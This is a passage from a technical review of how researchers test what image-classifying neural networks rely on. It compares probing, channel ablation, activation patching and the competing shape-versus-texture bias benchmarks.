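| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Object | 0 | 0 |
| Wall | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are 0 for the object and 1 for the wall, so the wall, the suppressor, gets all the credit for this photograph. The conditional values are 0.5 each. The wall by itself doesn't change the expected output, but once the object is visible, the wall shows whether the object is pale in dim light or dark in bright light. Wilming and colleagues likewise found that both kinds of Shapley value generally credit the suppressor.

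Conditional Shapley values are also "true to the data" in a narrower sense than ROAR is. They take the correlations between inputs from the data, but they still explain the trained network's output. If the network has learned to output "pneumonia" for every X-ray from one hospital, they will credit whatever identifies that hospital, even if a network trained on better-balanced X-rays would learn to recognise the disease.

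## Information a network holds but does not act on

Retraining tests what a new network could learn from the remaining pixels, and a similar test works on hidden layers. Researchers freeze a trained network, record its internal activity for many images, and train a small separate model, called a reader or probe, to predict an aspect of the image, such as colour, from that activity. If the reader succeeds on new images, the aspect is decodable from that layer, but the network's output may not depend on it.

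Suppose a hidden layer has two channels. Let s be the evidence for "cat" from the outline, and let c be 1 for an orange coat and 0 for a grey one:

h₁ = s + c and h₂ = c, with the "cat" logit h₁ − h₂ = s.

A reader can get the coat colour perfectly from h₂, but recolouring the cat changes both channels by the same amount, so the logit stays at s. Trained networks may contain similar arrangements. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) describes channels that reinforce or cancel each other within one output, and notes that hidden layers repeatedly turn out to retain much more information than any single output appears to use.

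*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a reader can recover a variable M from a network even though

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for all m₁ and m₂.

Decoding an aspect of the input from a network is evidence that the network uses it only if changing that aspect alone also changes the output. The same caution applies to brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

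A reader's failure to find information is also hard to interpret. Most readers are linear, so they compute only weighted sums. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found object information that a linear reader could barely recover from the image-processing part of two vision-language models, but could recover again later in the models. The information was probably there all along in another form. *Use and usability* (2026) explains that researchers still favour simple readers partly because they serve as a stand-in for what the next layer can extract. A more powerful reader finds more, but may do so with computations the network never performs.

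### Training on two cues

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built images in which they controlled how well each aspect, such as shape or texture, predicted the label. In their Trifeature set, each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In their Navon set, small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger letter, so the large letter is the shape and the small one the texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks on these images and applied linear readers to the upper layers. They trained the readers on images whose aspects were uncorrelated, so the readers could not use colour to predict shape.

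Before training, when the weights were random, colour could be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Shape was the next most decodable, then texture. On the Navon images, decoders for the untrained networks identified both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% from ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training a network to classify by one aspect made that aspect more decodable, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The irrelevant aspects became less decodable but stayed above chance.

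They then made two aspects each predict the label perfectly. With shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, and shape much less so. In two of the three layers they examined, shape was even less decodable than before training. With shape and texture, shape was more decodable, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. The ranking was the same in ResNet-50, and it was also the same before training. A cue that predicts every label can therefore become harder to decode during training.

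These image results concern decodability, but a simpler experiment without images also measured reliance. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones containing an easy cue, which a weighted sum can extract, and a hard cue, which requires a nonlinear calculation. The network relied more on the easy cue when it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the hard cue matched it 90% of the time. The easy cue was fairly decodable even when it didn't predict the label at all, whereas the hard cue was reliably decodable only when the network relied on it. Decoding may therefore be better evidence that a network uses an aspect of its input when that aspect can't already be decoded from an untrained network.

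### Outlines in hidden layers

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked for information about shape in networks trained on ImageNet. They repainted photographs with various textures and compared the networks' activity on pairs of images that shared either a shape or a texture. If a channel's values correlate across pairs with the same shape, the channel probably carries information about shape. From these correlations they estimated that 349 of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape and 692 encode texture.

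The figure of 349 is hard to take literally, because BagNet-9, a variant that sees only 9-by-9-pixel patches and so can't classify by an extended outline, still got 276 for shape. Comparing networks is more informative. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images, where texture doesn't help, got 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

The second test used a reader with three convolutional layers, trained to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to an object. The score measures how closely the marked pixels overlap with the correct mask, where 100 is perfect.

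| ResNet-50 below the reader | Object or background | Object class at each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained together with the reader | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The ImageNet network had never been trained on outlines, yet its last layer held nearly enough information to match a network trained for the task. Some of this performance comes from the reader, since a reader with one layer scored only 70.6 on the first task. The score of 58.0 with random weights shows how much of the score requires no learning in the network itself.

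Islam and colleagues found that, on ordinary photographs, readers recovered slightly worse outlines from the network trained on repainted images, at 76.4, than from the ImageNet network. Yet a network trained on repainted images classifies by shape much more often. On repainted photographs the order reversed, with 60.3 for the network trained on such images and 45.7 for the ImageNet network. The amount of shape a reader recovers therefore depends on the test images and is a poor guide to how much shape affects the network's answer. The researchers also trained new readers on only the channels most specific to shape or to texture. This showed which channels helped the readers, but not which ones determined the classifier's output.

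### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that fail when a misleading cue changes. In the Waterbirds task, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in images that combine a bird with a separate background. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

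Researchers froze every layer except the last, then trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination of class and misleading cue. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the misleading cue because only 1% of the images showed blond men. Training a new last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination from 46.9% to 88.3%.

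The frozen layers held the information needed for better answers, but the original output may still have used it. In another experiment, the background matched the bird in every training image, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94% without refitting, so it was already responding to the bird. They report that the logits on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a part from the bird and a part from the background. Suppose a duck adds 2 to the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The network then answers wrongly because the forest outweighs the duck, but it still relies on the duck, since removing it would change the lead by 2.

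The Waterbirds network had started from ImageNet training, where it could have learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder item below, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit on top always matched the label in training, the network relied on it entirely and got 0% accuracy on the worst mismatched group. A linear classifier trained on the network's features could still identify the lower item with high accuracy when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but did less well when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the classifier was accurate for all three kinds of item.

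Kirichenko and colleagues accept Hermann and Lampinen's evidence that training can suppress a useful cue, but argue that in many practical cases the network learns the relevant features well. The two results are compatible, because a cue can become less decodable and still be decodable enough for a new last layer to use. But a refitted last layer is a new decoder, so its success doesn't show what the old last layer used.

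Refitting also has limits. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, a refit on repainted images raised the share of answers that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on repainted images raised it to 81.4%.

### Switching off channels

Removing a channel tests whether the network acts on that channel's activity. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set chosen channels in the last convolutional layer to zero without retraining the network, then measured how well it distinguished each kind of scene from all the others in a balanced test, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

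| Channels switched off, out of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

The 20 channels are close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Switching them off lowered the network's accuracy across all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers ranked the channels on training images and measured these effects on new ones, so the ranking didn't simply reflect chance features of the test set.

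The four most important channels for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues assigned these labels by comparing the places where a channel was most active with the objects that another network marked in the image. The overlap can be small, as with a channel labelled "airplane" that had an overlap of 9.0% but distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Removing the "snow" channel may therefore remove more than information about snow. To conclude that the network uses snow, a researcher also has to change the snow in the photograph and check that both the channel and the network's answer change.

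Removing a channel can be badly misleading about what a network uses. In the two-channel cat classifier, switching off h₂ changes the logit from s to s + c, so the output starts to depend on coat colour. The intact network does not classify cats by colour, because h₂ cancels the colour in h₁.

Removing channels can also leave the output unchanged when the network does use their information, because other channels carry the same information. Redundant regions cause the same problem in occlusion. The ski-resort experiment partly guards against this by removing large groups of channels. Removing one direction, a weighted combination of channels, is a weaker test. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that in language models such a removal doesn't test necessity. One check is to train a new reader after the removal. If the new reader still recovers the aspect, an unchanged output doesn't show that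 the network ignores that aspect.

### Copying activity between images

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activity for one image, the base, with the corresponding activity for another, the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activity that is supposed to encode some aspect of the image. They then run the network on the base, overwrite the corresponding activity with the recording, and let the remaining layers compute the output. If the network uses the aspect as proposed, the output should change as it would if the base had the source's value for that aspect. *PLOT* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of image pairs for which this prediction is correct.

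Researchers call the same operation activation patching when they do it without a full theory of the network's calculation. Wang and Lu note that its use in vision models is growing. Researchers can copy a whole layer, a channel or a direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that many of these versions can be treated as copying a subspace, a set of directions.

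The choice matters even with two channels. Let the base be an orange cat with s = 2, so h = (3, 1) and the logit is 2. Let the source be a grey object with no cat-like outline, so h = (0, 0).

| What is copied | Activity afterwards | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels | (0, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ only | (3, 0) | 3 |
| The colour part of both channels | (2, 0) | 2 |

Copying both channels transfers the outline as well as the colour. Copying only h₂, from which a reader gets the colour, produces the activity for a grey cat with a stronger outline. Only the third copy matches the effect of recolouring the cat. A reader can thus be perfectly accurate and still identify the wrong part to copy. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a related problem, in which random variation in a limited sample makes a direction that the network doesn't use look informative. It recommends adjusting readers according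 to how well interventions along their directions work, as well as how well they decode.

In the handwritten-digit task of *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), a researcher can edit the image, by replacing a small digit with a large one or recolouring it, or overwrite a hidden value with the value from another image. Two versions of the task label every observed image identically, so accuracy on new images of the same kind can't show which aspect a network uses. The paper proves that any account based only on such observations, however many, will mispredict at least 36% of these interventions for some network that fits the observations.

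Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared decoding with copying in a vision transformer that counts black blocks in simple images. The network keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image, plus a summary list that gathers information for the final answer. In the last layers, the total count could be decoded from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's activity from another image had no effect on the answer, apparently because the summary list no longer took in information from the patches. Copying the summary list changed the answer only in the last layers. The count could already be decoded from it with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying it there had no effect, probably because later layers were still writing new information into it.

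The opposite mismatch also occurred in the middle layers, where copying the activity of an object present in both images could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though a reader recovered the total count from such patches only weakly. The activity might carry an intermediate result that the reader wasn't trained to find. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one trained transformer. Their results show that the mismatch can occur, but not how common it is in convolutional networks.

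Evidence from convolutional networks is more limited. For a Stanford student project, *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, Bunnapradist trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish three invented classes by their background colour and shapes. Bunnapradist then used distributed alignment search, which adjusts the directions to copy so that the output follows the source as often as possible. The output followed the background colour in 95% of interventions, the colour of a shape in 76% and the type of shape in 68%. This suggests a preference for the background, but there were only 60 image pairs per aspect, and the search was designed to find copies that change the answer. Running it on an aspect unrelated to the classes would show how much success the search can produce by itself.

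Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible search can match any network to any algorithm. Distributed alignment search is less flexible because it only rotates the layer's coordinates, but this restriction assumes that the network encodes aspects along straight directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that copying activity can transfer correlated aspects together or create internal states that don't normally occur, and that several pathways may do the same job. It recommends copying unrelated activity as a control, to check whether almost any disturbance of that size changes the answer.

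## Why tests of texture and shape give opposite answers

Another way to find out what a network uses is to test it on images in which two features conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. If the network answers "elephant", it is classifying that picture more by texture than by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues ran this test on over a thousand such pictures and concluded that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. Later tests have contradicted both this conclusion and each other.

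### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks recognised these much less well than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the difficulty. The researchers therefore looked for images that still resembled photographs but had the texture of one class and the shape of another.

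Style transfer produced the test images by adjusting an image until a network's responses matched the layout of one photograph and the texture statistics of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and bottle. The textures came from 48 images, three per category, including close-ups of animal skin and pictures of many bottles side by side. All four networks tested had classified every source image correctly. Ten people saw each of the 1,280 combined images for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that no answer was right or wrong.

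The result is a single number for each network or person:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images classified by their shape and N_texture the number classified by their texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

### How training changes the preference

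A network can classify much of ImageNet from texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues report that BagNet-9, which sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A BagNet-9 trained on the repainted images scored only 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0%. The shape bias of this ResNet-50 was 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs, so the same architecture can learn to prefer either texture or shape.

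Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked which part of ordinary training makes convolutional networks prefer texture. They first checked whether shape is harder for these networks to learn. On Navon images, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small letters that form it, and AlexNet did so with less data.

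They then looked at data augmentation, the random changes researchers make to training images. Standard training crops each photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges that part to full size. A crop often cuts through an object's outline but usually leaves some of its texture. The table gives results for ResNet-50, including how many conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture.

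| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Crops from the centre only | 28.4% | 16.3% | 41.1% | 70.7% |
| Random crops, half the images reduced to edges | 24.8% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 71.2% |
| Larger crops with colour changes, blur and noise, and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

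The last network classifies by shape more often than by texture, although it never trained on repainted images. Changing the network's design or training objective had much smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues also found that a separate decoder could recover more information about shape from the late layers than the networks' answers reflected.

### Removing one aspect at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict test:

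- The transferred texture isn't only texture. It also carries colour and pieces of outline, such as recognisable parts of chairs.
- The texture fills the whole image, including the background, whereas the shape appears once. A convolutional network combines evidence from all positions, so the texture has an advantage.
- The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

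The objection to the icons concerns only the human results, so it can't explain why the networks' answers matched the texture. The objection about pieces of outline is partly a disagreement about words. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so many bottles side by side are a texture even though each bottle has a shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks would then count as preferring texture. Burgert and colleagues would call the same behaviour reliance on local shape, and they suggest that the cue-conflict test had detected this reliance.

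Their own test suppresses one aspect at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffle the squares. A 3 by 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide and is meant to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up local shape. To suppress texture, they use a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives more weight to those of similar colour. This smooths a cat's fur while keeping the edge between the cat and a sofa fairly sharp. To suppress colour, they convert the image to greyscale.

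They validated these operators on 800 ImageNet photographs. They measured texture by the variance of brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. For shape, they compared the edges and brightness gradients at each position with those of the original. The table shows the combined scores, where 1 means no loss.

| Operator | Texture kept | Shape kept |
|---|---|---|
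| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating the squares of a 6 by 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Each operator mainly affects its intended aspect, but the scores have two weaknesses. The texture measures can't exceed 1, so they can't show whether the new edges between shuffled squares add fine detail. The shape measures compare fixed positions, so a cat's eye that moves intact to another part of the image counts as lost shape.

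For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly the ones a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one of five versions, and picked its category from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on suppressed images as a percentage of accuracy on intact ones.

| | Shape, 3 by 3 | Shape, 6 by 6 | Texture | Colour |
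|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

The standard ResNet50 loses 72% of its accuracy when local shape is broken up and 20% when texture is smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. In the same test, shape was not the most important feature for every kind of image. Networks trained on satellite photographs depended more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, and many networks trained on medical images lost a lot of accuracy without colour.

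The comparison with people supports their title less. People lose about eleven times as much accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle as from the bilateral filter, whereas the standard ResNet50 loses only about three and a half times as much. So this network does rely more heavily on texture than people do, as Geirhos and colleagues claimed.

Some of the loss attributed to shape may come from the lines that shuffling creates between squares. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied these lines onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet50 scored 0.540 with the lines alone and 0.069 with full shuffling, so the lines alone caused about half the loss. The lines also interrupt some contours, so the control doesn't measure the artefact alone. If the lines also caused half of the 72% loss on the 6 by 6 grid, the remaining 36% would still exceed the 20% loss from smoothing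 texture, but by much less.

The ranking also depends on the grid. With a 3 by 3 shuffle, the standard ResNet50 keeps 83% of its accuracy, slightly more than the 80% it keeps without texture. A researcher who used that grid to test shape would conclude that the network relies slightly more on texture. Burgert and colleagues reasonably treat the two grids as tests of different kinds of shape, but their main conclusion then applies only to structure that is preserved in 75-pixel pieces and lost in 37-pixel ones.

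Within those limits, the result holds for most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average class kept 24% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle and 62% after the bilateral filter, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions include zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls.

### How one network can give both results

A network can have a preference for texture and still rely more on shape. Suppose a classifier gives each class 1 point if the shape matches it and 2 points if the texture does. Suppose also that every photograph has a distinctive shape, but only 70% have a distinctive texture, because metal or plain fabric could belong to many classes.

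In a cue-conflict test with distinctive textures, the texture class always beats the shape class by 2 points to 1, so the shape bias is 0%. Removing the texture from ordinary photographs doesn't lower accuracy, because the correct class still gets 1 point for shape and the other classes get none. Removing the shape does lower accuracy, because the network then has to guess on the 30% of photographs without a distinctive texture.

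So a shape bias of 22% doesn't conflict with the finding that breaking up local shape does more harm than smoothing texture. But Geirhos and colleagues also make a stronger claim that does conflict with it, that ordinary recognition depends mainly on texture. Their cue-conflict test can't establish this claim, because a photograph of a real cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's texture.

### What the preference ratio leaves out

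Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how preference is measured. A network that answers by shape on 8% of the images and by texture on 2% has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2) = 80%. A network that answers by shape on 80% and by texture on 20% has the same shape bias, although the first network recognises the shape or the texture in only 10% of the images.

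The problem also affects comparisons between networks. In the experiment by Hermann and colleagues, reducing half the training images to edges raised the shape bias from 19.5% to 24.8%. But shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. Most of the increase in shape bias came from the drop in texture answers. The problem doesn't undermine every result, since shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% in the network with the highest shape bias.

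Restricting the labels also distorts the results. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, a test that considers only "cat" and "dog" records "cat". Kim and colleagues report that, averaged over a set of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the restriction raised correct shape answers from 4% to 20% and correct texture answers from 21% to 30%. For an ordinary ResNet-50, however, it hardly changed the ratio, which was 19% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set.

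The images are also hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both the shape and the texture in each image, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. People may therefore have chosen shape so often partly because they couldn't identify the texture.

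### A benchmark with separate cues

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. It has 20 classes: ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. Each class has 300 source images. For the shape images, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

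The score depends on where the correct class ranks among all the network's possible answers:

score = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i,

where r_i is the rank of the correct class for image i and N is the number of images. An image contributes 1 if the correct class comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. Kim and colleagues call the two scores shape and texture sensitivity, but they don't measure the effect of small changes, as a gradient does. They measure how close one cue, by itself, comes to being sufficient. The table compares them with the shape bias from the older cue-conflict images.

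| Network | Shape bias, cue conflict | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, mixed and distorted images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and repainted images | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The BagNet-9 result is a good sign for the benchmark, because a network that sees only tiny patches should fail on outlines. The ordinary ResNet-50 does about equally well with either cue. Mixing and distorting training images leaves the cue-conflict result almost unchanged but improves the scores for both cues. Strong adversarial training greatly increases the preference for shape on the old images, but the resulting network recognises both cues less well than the ordinary one.

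Kim and colleagues compared groups of ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape, and adversarial training to have no effect. On REFINED-BIAS, all four significantly increased the preference, and adversarial training had no significant effect. On the cue-conflict images, only two of the four had a significant effect, while adversarial training strongly increased the preference. A suppression test based on Burgert and colleagues' method didn't show the expected pattern either.

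This validation depends on the expectations behind it being right. Adversarial training could change which cue determines a network's answer when the two conflict, without making either cue easier to recognise alone. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training makes model metamers more recognisable to people, so it changes what a network's response preserves. The cue-conflict result may therefore be a correct measurement of something that REFINED-BIAS doesn't measure.

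The benchmark has other limits. Its shape images are white lines on black, the kind of unfamiliar image that Geirhos and colleagues wanted to avoid. Ordinary convolutional networks still classified 46% of them correctly, which suggests that the problem is moderate. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so a gap between the scores may reflect differences between the classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes without such distinctive cues, none of the four kinds of training had a significant effect, but adversarial training did. The finding that ResNet-50 uses shape and texture about equally therefore applies to classes chosen because one cue identifies them well.

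### Matching the strength of suppression

Kim and colleagues leave open whether smoothing texture and shuffling squares are equally severe. Whichever removes more of the information that distinguishes the categories should lower accuracy more, even in a network that doesn't rely especially on the aspect being suppressed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They point out that shifting a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape scores Burgert and colleagues used, although the object remains just as recognisable.

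They measure damage by how far apart the categories remain. They take 800 photographs, selected in the way Burgert and colleagues describe, and compute a fixed set of wavelet features, which record how much detail of each size and direction appears in each region. They then compress these features and find the directions that best separate the 16 categories in the intact photographs. Each photograph, intact or suppressed, becomes a point z_i in this space. If μ_k is the average of category k, μ the average of all points and n_k the number of images in the category, the separability is

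J = Σ_k n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖² / Σ_k Σ_{i in k} ‖z_i − μ_k‖².

The top measures how far the categories are from one another, and the bottom how spread out each one is. The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is the share of separability lost:

SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_intact.

For example, suppose two cats lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and two dogs at 6 and 8. The category averages are 1 and 7, so J is 36/4 = 9. If blurring moves the cats to 1 and 3 and the dogs to 5 and 7, J falls to 16/4 = 4, and the SDI is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

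Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. They varied the strength of both and compared accuracy at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

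### Did the matching reverse the result?

The matching could have caused the reversal, but Jiang and colleagues also replaced both main operators in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. Their own results before the matching suggest that the operators matter more. The table gives the accuracy retained at one representative setting of each operator.

| Network | Blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
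| ResNet50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

At these settings, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur, so matching was needed to reverse the order only for EfficientNet. The two settings may have similar SDI values and so already be nearly matched, but Jiang and colleagues don't give those values alongside the accuracies.

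The change in the shape operator is especially large. The grid distortion in the table disrupts shape at least as much as a 6 by 6 shuffle, according to the edge and gradient measures, yet ResNet50 keeps 72% of its accuracy under distortion and only 28% under shuffling. The two experiments may have used differently trained copies of ResNet50, and they score answers differently, but Burgert and colleagues' 28% rises only to 36% if the highest-ranked category counts as the answer. A more likely explanation is that the two operators suppress different parts of shape. Distortion bends a cat's face but leaves the eyes above the nose, whereas shuffling cuts the face into pieces and scatters them.

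Blur also differs from the bilateral filter. It removes more texture, but it softens outlines too, so a loss of accuracy under blur is not purely a loss from missing texture. Burgert and colleagues did use blur in a supplementary experiment, with rotated squares as the shape operator, and found much the same pattern as before on ordinary photographs. The three published comparisons are:

| Operators compared | Greater loss before matching | Greater loss after matching |
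|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter and shuffled squares | Shape | No published result |
| Blur and rotated squares | Shape | No published result |
| Blur and grid distortion | Texture, in four of five networks | Texture, in all five |

Matching could still reverse the first two comparisons, and the SDI might not measure lost information accurately enough to show whether it does. Jiang and colleagues fitted the feature space to the same 800 photographs on which they measured separability, and kept up to 512 components. With that many components, much of the separation can be accidental. Even if the category labels were random, a weighted sum of 512 components fitted to 800 images would on average explain 512/799, or about 64%, of the variation in membership of any one category. Any operator that moves the points will destroy some of this accidental separation without removing real information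 about the categories. If blur and distortion destroy it at different rates, they can have equal SDI values but remove different amounts of real information.

The handcrafted features may also miss information that the networks use. Jiang and colleagues shrink each photograph from 224 to 128 pixels across before computing the features, so patterns that repeat more often than about every 3.5 pixels of the original are lost or distorted. Blur removes this kind of detail, so the SDI may understate the damage from blur, which would make the networks appear more dependent on texture than they are. Jiang and colleagues report that three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, which supports the formula more than the choice of features. They also say their conclusions depend on the operators, networks, photographs and features they chose.

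### Separating calibration from the choice of operator

Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both ask whether a trained network loses more when shape is suppressed or when texture is. Their answers conflict if "shape" and "texture" are meant generally, but both can be true if the claims are about particular operators, since a ResNet50 may tolerate bending better than blur, and smoothing better than shuffling.

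An experiment could separate the effect of matching the levels of damage from the effect of the operators. Researchers would apply both texture operators and all three shape operators, each at many strengths, to the same photographs and trained networks. For each of the six pairs, they would compare the losses at the published settings and again at matched levels of damage. They would fit the SDI on separate photographs and repeat the grid-line control for shuffled and rotated squares.

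A second measure of damage should not depend on handcrafted features. One option is to train a new network on suppressed images for each operator and strength, then match the operators' strengths by the accuracy these networks reach. Retraining is a poor test of reliance, but it suits calibration, which aims to measure how much usable information remains.

If unequal damage explains the dispute, matching the damage should reverse the result for the bilateral filter and shuffled squares, so that all six pairs agree. If the operators explain it, that pair should still show a greater loss from suppressing shape, while blur and distortion should still show a greater loss from suppressing texture. In that case, no single statement about reliance on "shape" would be correct, and researchers would have to say whether they mean the bend of an outline, the arrangement of parts or the structure within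 a part.

The matched ranges may overlap only at mild strengths, because a bilateral filter that keeps outlines sharp may never do as much damage as a 6 by 6 shuffle. The experiment would then provide little evidence about severe suppression, where Burgert and colleagues found their largest effect.

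## Tests on networks whose right answer is known

It is hard to settle what an ImageNet network uses because nobody knows the correct answer. One way to avoid this problem is to design images in which one aspect determines the label and everything else is random. A network that classifies new images of this kind correctly must get its information from that aspect, and a heatmap that marks something else appears to be wrong. Katakam's four-pixel T and L shapes were a test of this kind.

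These tests can mislead because the designer controls the labels but not the network, which may solve the task in an unplanned way. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found an example in a benchmark that Adebayo and others had built in 2020. Its photographs showed dogs and birds, and the background always matched the animal, so Adebayo and others counted a heatmap as correct only if it marked the background. But a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on these photographs was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both, so a heatmap that marked the animal could also have been correct.

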